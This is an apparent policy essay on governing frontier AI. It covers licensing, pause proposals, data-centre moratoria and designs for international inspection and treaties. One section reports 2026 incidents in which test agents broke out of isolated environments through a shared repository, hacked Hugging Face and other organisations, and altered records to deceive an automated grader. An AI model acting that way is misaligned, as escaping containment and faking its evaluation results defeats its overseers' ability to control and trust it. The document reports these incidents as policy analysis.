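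Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. Critics of licensing answer that leaders may welcome rules that hurt their rivals more. But that does not explain everything the companies have done. In 2025 Altman turned against requiring approval before release, even though OpenAI was larger than in 2023 and could more easily have afforded a licence. A licence that regulators could refuse for OpenAI's best model would threaten the company, so AI companies have much more reason to welcome a licence that regulators always grant.

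A regulator can also serve the politicians who control it. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion piece from a conservative outlet, objects that the Sanders–Casar department would place extraordinary power in Washington and could become politicised. It compares the department with the loss-making Postal Service, which is weak evidence about safety regulation. The concern about politicisation is better founded. Hegseth used a supply-chain-risk law to punish Anthropic, and a licence that an official could revoke would be a more direct means of pressure. A president can also dismiss the head of a cabinet department at will.

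Courts could limit this abuse if officials had to give written reasons and the developer could appeal quickly. Senate negotiators discussed letting companies challenge a decision to block a model in court. But a company with a large legal budget could delay every refusal. A law could keep the model off the market for a short, fixed period while a judge decided, and allow an extension only if the government produced new evidence.

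Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies want the government rather than the companies to set the standards, and they want audits to be mandatory and independent. Letting developers choose and pay their own auditors can compromise that independence, because an auditor that finds too many faults may lose customers. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report each year on whether AI auditors remain independent. A stronger safeguard would be for the regulator to assign the auditors and for developers to fund them through a levy fixed by law.

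A regulator's funding can also make it depend on the companies it regulates. The FDA gets nearly half of its money from company fees and negotiates the terms with industry every five years. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides no new funding, according to Chemical Facility Security News. The Department of Energy would then have to take money from other work or test fewer models. An agency without enough experts would also depend more on what the companies told it.

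The bill also calls for classified testing. Keeping instructions for making a weapon secret is reasonable, but classified testing would make favouritism harder to detect. The bill's blind evaluations could help if the testers did not know whose model they were examining. Publishing the criteria and the overall results would let rivals, journalists and legislators see whether similar models got similar treatment.

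Lawmakers have not agreed on whether federal rules should replace state ones. The Senate draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. In the same statement as Franklin, another supporter of the FRONTIER Act praised its uniform standards as an alternative to a patchwork of 50 state systems. A single set of rules would be cheaper to follow, especially for a small company, but states could not step in if the federal regulator became too close to the industry or to the president. The coalition that wrote to the Senate wants a federal minimum that states can exceed, which would cost developers more but would let a state act when the federal government did not.

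## Pausing or slowing the development of stronger models

A pause would stop or slow a whole class of work at once, whereas a licensing regulator would judge models one at a time. Campaigners have asked for a pause since 2023, and employees and executives of AI companies later joined them, though the people asking mean very different things by it. By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each halted some of their own work, but no government had ordered a general pause.

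### Four calls compared

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers, with governments imposing a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. Other AI work could continue.

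The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" (2023) said that major decisions about AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". It collected 31,810 signatures, but the leading developers kept training models. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause.

PauseAI, a protest movement founded in the Netherlands two months later, wants a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations. Its proposal (PauseAI, 2024) would require an international agency's approval for large training runs and releases, and would allow general systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety could be guaranteed. A model would count as more powerful if it had over 10¹² parameters, took over 10²⁵ operations to train, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. A later version (PauseAI, 2025) refers instead to "the most powerful general AI systems",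 since many models had passed GPT-4 by then.

PauseAI would end the pause only when developers know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control, and would make it permanent if that proves impossible. The movement considers superintelligence too powerful for any single company or country to control. In its charter, PauseAI Global (2026) objects to leaving the decisions to "a handful of developers".

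The agency itself would have great power. PauseAI suggests requiring the agency's approval for training runs of models above, for example, 1 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a model of that size is 2 gigabytes and can run on an ordinary laptop. With that threshold, the agency would control training at universities and small companies as well as at frontier developers.

The one-sentence statement on superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute has gathered more than 134,000 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The statement does not mention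 concentrated power or specify who would enforce the ban, but requiring public buy-in would give people outside the industry a say.

The mildest of the four calls came from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers, including chief executives and chief scientists, published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They thought society might need the "option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The letter had 1,224 signatures by the time thezvi discussed it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

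The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the employees did not ask for a stop or a pause. Their request to the government also doesn't mention public consent or concentrated power. Some of the signatories run the companies that, according to the 2023 letter, should not be trusted with these decisions.

| Call | What would stop | For how long | Who would enforce it | What would end it |
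|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The companies, or governments if they failed to agree | Time, with shared safety rules expected by then |
| PauseAI's proposal | Training of the most powerful general systems | Indefinitely | An international agency under a treaty | Proof of safety, and democratic control |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Indefinitely | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public support |
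| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

The statement and the employees' letter drew broad support partly because they did not settle the hardest choices. A retired admiral and a Nobel-winning economist can agree that superintelligence needs public support even if they disagree about who would inspect data centres. PauseAI's plan is more detailed, which makes it easier to criticise.

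### The agent incidents of 2026

The employees published their letter days after a serious failure of control at OpenAI. In July, the company was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. It ran many copies as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, in test environments that were supposed to be isolated. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, describes how the agents communicated through a software repository shared between the environments. Together they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models, and then tried to deceive the automated grader by altering the records of what they had done.

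METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The American Conservative wrote that the agents were looking for answers to the test, but METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the grader worked.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called such behaviour a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders later said that an OpenAI agent had hacked Australia's healthcare system. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he cited the Australian prime minister as his source and called the hack the first known breach of a sovereign government by a rogue AI system.

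In these cases, developers lost control of their agents, which strengthened the safety argument for a pause. None of the cases is evidence that an executive or official used AI to gain power, and they did not show whether a pause would make power more or less concentrated.

### What the companies paused

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, when it was used to prepare models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on internet access, the company said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models when these activities involved software tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had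 additional safeguards.

The government had already delayed some releases that summer. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials found it had similar capabilities. The executive branch could therefore hold back a finished model without a licensing law, but these delays did not stop the companies from training new models.

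In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow improvements in capability so that safety work can keep up. He was especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* lists his steps:

1. Developers would give independent evaluators the same access to their systems as employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what others did.
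2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government involvement where necessary.
3. Democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, which Amodei expected to be much harder.

Altman promised OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed Amodei's call, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

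*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes principles for legislation and describes Anthropic's voluntary measures. The company had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would use the time to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the wait could lengthen. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

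In an essay published the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence gets ahead of people. They also called for developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each new capability threshold. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) quotes their argument that shared standards would keep cautious companies from suffering "a competitive disadvantage".

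Anthropic's delay is hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to start. The company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its stock market filing of 26 October. A false statement there would be a legal risk, so the delay is probably real. But Anthropic kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Customers noticed little change, although the company held back some newer models.

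Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, it would take six more generations of Claude to reach the level of ability that worries him. If each wait delayed the next generation by its full length, six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could still improve models by other means while they waited.

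### The political response

President Trump rejected the slowdown in September on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. The two governments whose agreement matters most thus both treated a slowdown as a question of national power.

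Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in August. *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he quoted their own safety pledges and warned that the Senate would act if they did not pause. In September, Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in Congress for a pause and a ban. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence the same month.

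The calls grew more urgent after the midterm elections. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. Common Dreams reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by asking Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence. Sanders wanted the new Democratic majority to do both and to halt data-centre construction nationwide.

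Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down or asked the government to require it. Fithian wanted developers to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiated with China. He said this would mean "taking power out of industry leaders' hands", and he thought that was why executives avoided the idea.

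On 2 December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), he said that people who dismissed the danger were asking the public to trust the multibillionaires who own the main AI companies. He plans to reintroduce his bill in the session starting in January. Trump's opposition makes a federal pause, like a general licensing law, unlikely before 2029.

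### Halting data-centre construction

A moratorium on data centres would limit the computing power available for AI instead of regulating the models. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that in the November midterms, voters approved 46 of 47 local measures restricting data-centre development. Some of these measures halt construction and others only limit it.

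A moratorium on construction is simpler to enforce than a ban on a particular kind of training, because construction is easy to see. Local measures also let voters decide something that directly affects AI companies, which the companies' voluntary pauses do not. But a developer turned away by one county can build in another.

A national moratorium on data centre construction would be harder to avoid, but it wouldn't stop anyone from training a stronger model in one that already exists. Owners could also replace old chips. If new chips do twice as much work with the same electricity, a 100-megawatt data centre can double its computing power without any construction.

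Unless the law included other measures, a national moratorium would therefore favour companies that already own data centres. A newcomer could not build its own and would have to rent from an established company, possibly a competitor. Rents would probably rise as demand grew, including for hospitals and small businesses that use cloud services for other purposes. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring owners to rent out part of their capacity on equal terms, or by reserving some for universities and public agencies.

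### Who would gain from a pause

A training pause's effect on competition depends on who has to pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose a leader is four months ahead of a follower, both normally progress at the same speed, and a pause lasts six months.

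If only the leader stops developing stronger models, a follower that starts four months of normal progress behind will catch up after four months and be two months ahead after six. If the rule forbids training beyond the leader's starting level, the follower can catch up but not overtake.

| Who has to stop | Leader after six months | Follower after six months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | 0 | +2 | Follower leads by two months |
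| Anyone who reaches the leader's starting level | 0 | 0 | Neither leads |
| Everyone, immediately | 0 | −4 | Leader still leads by four months |

The 2023 letter would have worked like the second row, because it set the limit at GPT-4, the strongest model available. OpenAI would have had to wait while others caught up. Musk signed the letter and launched xAI, a competitor, later that year. This shows who can benefit when a limit is set at the leader's level, though it does not prove that he signed for commercial reasons.

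Anthropic's voluntary delay is a smaller version of the case in the first row. A six-week delay would cut a four-month lead to about two and a half months, so Amodei had good reason to call that substantial. On 1 December, the day after his essay, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters, which shows how little one company's pause restrains the others.

The calculation leaves out the work a leader can do during a pause. Its researchers can still look for better training methods, and it can gain customers and acquire chips. If that work produced half the usual progress, the leader would reach +3 soon after restarting. It would then be ahead of the follower in the first row, even though it alone had stopped training. A pause sets a leader back much less if it covers only large training runs.

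The effect on concentration of power also depends on whether companies stop training, using or releasing their models. Musk's suggestion that they keep doing research but withhold new capabilities would concentrate power the most, because the developer would have a better model than anyone outside. Anthropic's 14-day rule partly addresses this danger by limiting a company's use of its own model, but the company can still use the model for other internal work. Delaying pretraining avoids the problem during the delay, because the stronger model does not yet exist.

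A pause that binds all developers preserves the leader's advantage over its rivals, but it also stops developers from pulling further ahead of everyone else. A six-month pause would give legislators and courts time to understand models that would otherwise be out of date by the time they acted. The benefit depends on their using that time to create rules, train inspectors and open the companies to scrutiny, because otherwise the companies would resume with their lead intact.

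### Who decides when to resume

A pause with a fixed end date ends automatically, but it may end before developers have solved the problem that prompted it. A pause that lasts until developers meet certain conditions avoids this, but it gives power to whoever judges whether they have met them. Under the 2023 letter's proposal, AI laboratories and outside experts would have written safety rules together, so the companies would have helped set the standard for their own release from the pause. PauseAI would give the decision to an international agency. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the pause would last until the new federal department had written its rules, so the department's head and the president would have considerable influence over when development resumed.

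The October 2025 statement sets two conditions, scientific agreement and public support, without saying how to measure either. Scientists disagree about how dangerous AI is, and the signatories did not specify how many scientists would have to agree or who would ask them. Public support is just as hard to define, since poll results on a pause vary widely with the wording of the question. A vote in an elected legislature would be a clearer form of consent, though the result would also affect other countries.

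Developers could agree in advance on what would trigger a pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, would have them pause together when tests find that a model has dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Agreeing on the test beforehand would leave less room for a company to decide that its own model was harmless, though someone would still have to run the test and interpret the results.

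At present, each company decides for itself whether to pause or slow development. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving that decision to Amodei, whose company was ahead in the race when he asked everyone to slow down. Amodei has acknowledged a version of this problem. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he named AI companies in January as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control data centres and frontier models and can influence many millions of users.

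Giving outside evaluators access to AI companies could make pauses easier to verify. The evaluators could report any danger they found, but a company could still resume development unless a law or contract prevented it. The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence, and writes that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years for this work.

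### A pact among competitors

Amodei's second step and the essay by Altman and Brockman both depend on competitors accepting the same limits. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why developers struggle to accept limits separately. In the example of a six-month pause, two developers keep their relative positions if both stop, but if only one stops, it loses six months to the other. Each therefore has a reason to keep going regardless of what it expects the other to do, even if both would prefer a slower race.

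An agreement could solve this problem but might break American antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. A promise not to make better products until a certain date closely resembles a cartel's promise to limit production. A safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

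The companies have sought an antitrust exemption, which *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls "a ruse". The American Conservative likewise argues that pacing would create a cartel. These critics have a point, because four leading developers that agreed to slow down could save money on training while customers kept paying for existing models. They might also exchange plans about prices or customers under cover of safety talks.

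An exemption could be much narrower than permission for competitors to slow down together. They could share information about security flaws and agent incidents, with a government official present and a published record, while the law still barred any discussion of prices, customers or release dates. Each developer could also pause without making an agreement, as Anthropic did.

If Congress required the pause by law, developers would not need a private pact. Amodei calls regulating all American frontier companies the most effective method, because it would include those unwilling to cooperate. Regulation would also let elected representatives set the terms. Critics could still say the pause favours large companies, since a law that stopped everyone immediately would protect the leader's position just as a pact would.

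### Rival states, secret work and stored-up computing power

The most common objection to an American pause is that China would catch up. Amodei estimates that a six-month pause by the United States alone would use up between half and all of the American lead. A 90-day wait for each generation of models would use it up after about two to four generations, if every wait caused a full 90-day delay and Chinese developers did not slow down. This is a serious drawback for people who fear that an autocratic state will dominate the world.

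PauseAI accepts much of the objection. It says that countries and companies cannot be expected to pause for long while others continue, though it wants the United States to begin immediately. Its *Theory of Change* lists the desire to have the best AI first as one reason no pause exists. PauseAI proposes a global agreement, and supporters add that extinction would threaten China as much as America. A short American pause could help start negotiations if the American lead is large enough to survive it. A long pause would need Chinese participation, and the Global Times' response suggests that Beijing would first have to believe the pause was not meant to keep China behind.

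A general pause could be worse for the balance of power than no pause if some developers kept training in secret. If the leader in the example did so while the follower obeyed, its lead would grow from four months to ten. The developer most willing to break the rules would then have exclusive access to the strongest models. Training a frontier model is difficult to hide because it requires many chips and employees. Employees might report secret training, given how many signed "Pacing the Frontier". Training at a state's own military laboratory would be harder to expose, so any lasting pause depends on verification between states.

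Another objection is that developers would accumulate chips during a pause and then leap ahead. If available computing power doubled every six months, the first training run after a six-month pause could be twice as large as the last one before it. This jump might be more dangerous than steady progress, and the companies that had bought the most chips would gain the most. *Mitigating pause failures* replies that such a build-up is unlikely, that PauseAI would also pause relevant hardware improvements, and that training should not resume until developers know how to make AI safe. Halting data-centre construction would also limit the build-up, so it makes more sense alongside a training pause than as a substitute for one.

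A longer pause has to cover more activities. PauseAI expects that better chips and methods will eventually let people train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars. It therefore suggests considering limits on chip improvements and on the publication of new algorithms, enforced the way states ban illegal pornography. An authority that could censor computer science and restrict consumer hardware would itself be a major concentration of power. A pause of six months or a year mostly avoids the need for such controls, because training a frontier model will probably still require conspicuous amounts of money and equipment.

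Some researchers also argue that they need stronger models to learn how to make AI safe. PauseAI would let its proposed agency approve certain training runs for this purpose. The exception is reasonable, but it would give the approved laboratories better models than anyone else. These laboratories would hold less power over others if they had to publish their safety findings and give outside researchers supervised access to the models.

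A pause could also delay medical advances. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, some people would die because of a six-month pause. PauseAI would exempt narrow systems such as those that detect cancer in medical images, and the 2023 letter would have let laboratories keep improving existing models. These exceptions would preserve some of the benefits, but not discoveries that require a more capable general model.

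## International oversight of AI development

A long pause, or any other worldwide limit on frontier models, would need countries to check on one another. Proposals for international oversight follow three main designs. Inspectors could examine AI projects that companies and governments continue to run, a treaty could ban the largest training runs everywhere, or governments could build the strongest systems together in one joint project. The European Commission can already order a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, but as of early December 2026 no body with worldwide reach could inspect a frontier developer or stop its training.

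### An agency of inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. They published this six days after Altman asked the Senate for a national licensing agency.

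The agency would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, set security requirements, and restrict how widely developers could release their models. Altman and his co-authors thought tracking computing and energy use could make such oversight workable. Companies would adopt parts of the system voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then make them compulsory.

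OpenAI wanted the agency to concentrate on dangers to humanity's survival and leave other questions, such as what an AI system may say, to individual countries. Companies and open-source projects could develop models well below the threshold without licences or audits. Both restrictions would limit the agency's power. But the proposal does not specify which countries would have to join, where the threshold would be, or what would happen to a developer that refused an inspection.

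A refusal might be handled as it is under the IAEA's rules, which allow its board to report a country to the United Nations Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them, including the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. Sanctions can also fail. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and has kept its weapons despite sanctions.

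The IAEA mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises do not have to open their weapons programmes to it. An AI agency would have to start with the most powerful countries, because they have the most advanced projects.

### A treaty that caps training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would stop the development of stronger general models, potentially for decades. It was written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the danger of AI escaping human control.

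The United States and China would lead the treaty, and MIRI expects that nearly all other countries could be persuaded to join. An Executive Council, at first made up of only those two countries, would set policy and the budget. It would also appoint the head of a technical body that coordinated inspections. The Council could act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions.

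The rules for training depend on how much computation it uses:

- Below 10²² operations, developers would need no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, they would have to submit their code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the training in writing.
- Above 10²⁴ operations, training would be illegal, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

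The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the upper limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but developers could not use more than 10²³ operations to train them further.

Like the thresholds in licensing bills, the cap would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴), barely above the level at which monitoring starts. The treaty would therefore also ban research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish research that the technical body had prohibited.

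If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They could then disrupt the project by other means, even in a country that had never joined. The draft would have countries gather their chips into known data centres, partly so that other countries could disable them if necessary. These powers make the treaty harder to defy than an agency that can only report a breach, but they also give the strongest countries grounds to attack a weaker country's computers.

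### How inspectors would check chips and data centres

Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge software. The best AI chips depend on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

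Countries would have 120 days to find and declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Owners of large data centres could keep them, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely.

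Because counting chips does not show what they are doing, inspectors would also use cameras, measure electricity, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check the results. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so limiting a data centre to slow cables could let it serve users but not train a large model. The IAEA already monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals.

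Training on chips that a country had never declared would be the hardest violation to catch. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 runs at half its top speed, or about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that rate, a training run would reach the treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations in 10²⁴ ÷ (number of chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) seconds.

| Undeclared H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Difficulty of finding them, according to Scher and colleagues |
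|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Challenging |
| 100 | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |

A government could break the limit within weeks using a cluster of 1,000 chips, which would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices and which foreign inspectors might not find. But the resulting model would probably be weaker than the best models the treaty still allows people to use, which developers trained with far more computation. The main danger would be a government that kept such a cluster running for years while its researchers found better methods. Interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers might expose this when satellites and power meters could not.

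The case for the draft's approach to existing models has already weakened. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that running those models would do little to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Since then, Amodei has called for developers to slow down, partly because AI systems are helping to build their successors. If existing models can do useful AI research, inspectors would also have to check what people use them for. Scher and colleagues accept that this would be more invasive and might be impossible.

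### A joint project

OpenAI's 2023 proposal also suggested that major governments could set up one project that many existing efforts would join. As an alternative, it proposed an agreement to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year, backed by an international agency. It did not explain who would control the joint project or own its models.

In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other such work, support the consortium collectively and share its benefits fairly. Companies could still build AI systems for particular tasks. The proposal does not detail the rules governments would need to enforce the ban.

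Such a project would still need inspections. Its monopoly would last only until someone trained a comparable model in secret, so its members would need to find and monitor chips, much as MIRI proposes. The inspecting countries would also own the strongest AI, which would give them commercial and military reasons to judge everyone else strictly.

Scher and colleagues list a joint, cautious AI project under global monitoring among the possible conditions for lifting the treaty's restrictions. They suggest that world leaders might first want to solve problems such as concentrated power.

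### What existed by December 2026

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in August 2025. The international bodies that deal with AI have very different memberships, but none can inspect a developer.

| Body | Who takes part | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts, serving as individuals | Publish an annual assessment of the evidence, without telling governments what to do |
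| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies and civil society | Discuss cooperation and share experience |
| UN Security Council | 15 countries, five with a veto | Order sanctions or authorise force against threats to peace |
| US–China dialogue on AI | The two governments | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| US–China incident channel | The two governments | Warn each other of serious incidents, once it is running |

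The panel is the closest match to the international scientific organisations that Americans favoured in the 2025 survey, but it covers only non-military AI and has no authority over companies. The United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing its members.

The Security Council has much greater powers but has not used them to regulate AI development. The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei briefed the Council on 23 September 2026 about the dangers of their technology, but the briefing imposed no obligations. Either the United States or China could veto a binding resolution.

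Two days after the briefing, Presidents Trump and Xi finished a summit in Washington. It ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments instead announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

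The White House gave no date for opening the US-China communication channel for AI incidents. It was also unclear which incidents would justify using it and what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the agreement.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes what the planned channel still lacks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to do so. One likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm,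 such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

A working channel between Washington and Beijing could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered it. This would work only if the company first reported the break-in to the US government and Beijing then believed the message. As of early December, Congress had not passed a law requiring such reports.

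Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would cover good practice in testing advanced models, human control and the incident channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After the meeting on 19 November, he said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). "Involved" could mean anything from approving each strike to setting general orders, and a spoken commitment gives neither side a way to check that the other is keeping it.

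The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough at the meeting between Xi and Trump. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the restrictions, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet.

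Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results might be close to the most that relations between the US and China allow, according to VOA. MIRI's treaty would require the two countries to open their data centres to each other's inspectors. They are a long way from that, but regularly reporting accidents could be a first step. Scher and colleagues also want to start with confidence-building measures and add the stricter rules later.

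### Whether one project would be safer than a race

The case against a joint project is largely about the power it would have if nobody else had comparable AI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) identifies three ways in which merging all Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence would concentrate power.

Centralizing AI development in one project could concentrate power in three ways. First, the project would have no rivals. Competing developers have the expertise to notice each other's misconduct and a reason to expose it. Without them, the people running the project could more easily hide a secret loyalty in its models or keep the best ones for themselves. Second, everyone else could have less access to AI. Companies that compete for customers have to sell good products soon and at a reasonable price, but a monopoly can hold its best systems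 back. Third, the project could develop closer ties with the US government, because a president has limited time to deal with AI companies and could work much more closely with one project than with five.

Forethought concludes that centralising Western AI development in a single project is "probably net bad", but is very uncertain. A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, which might otherwise neglect safety to stay ahead. It might also protect its models better against theft. But China might respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the models. Governments could also reduce dangerous racing by regulating several companies, without merging them.

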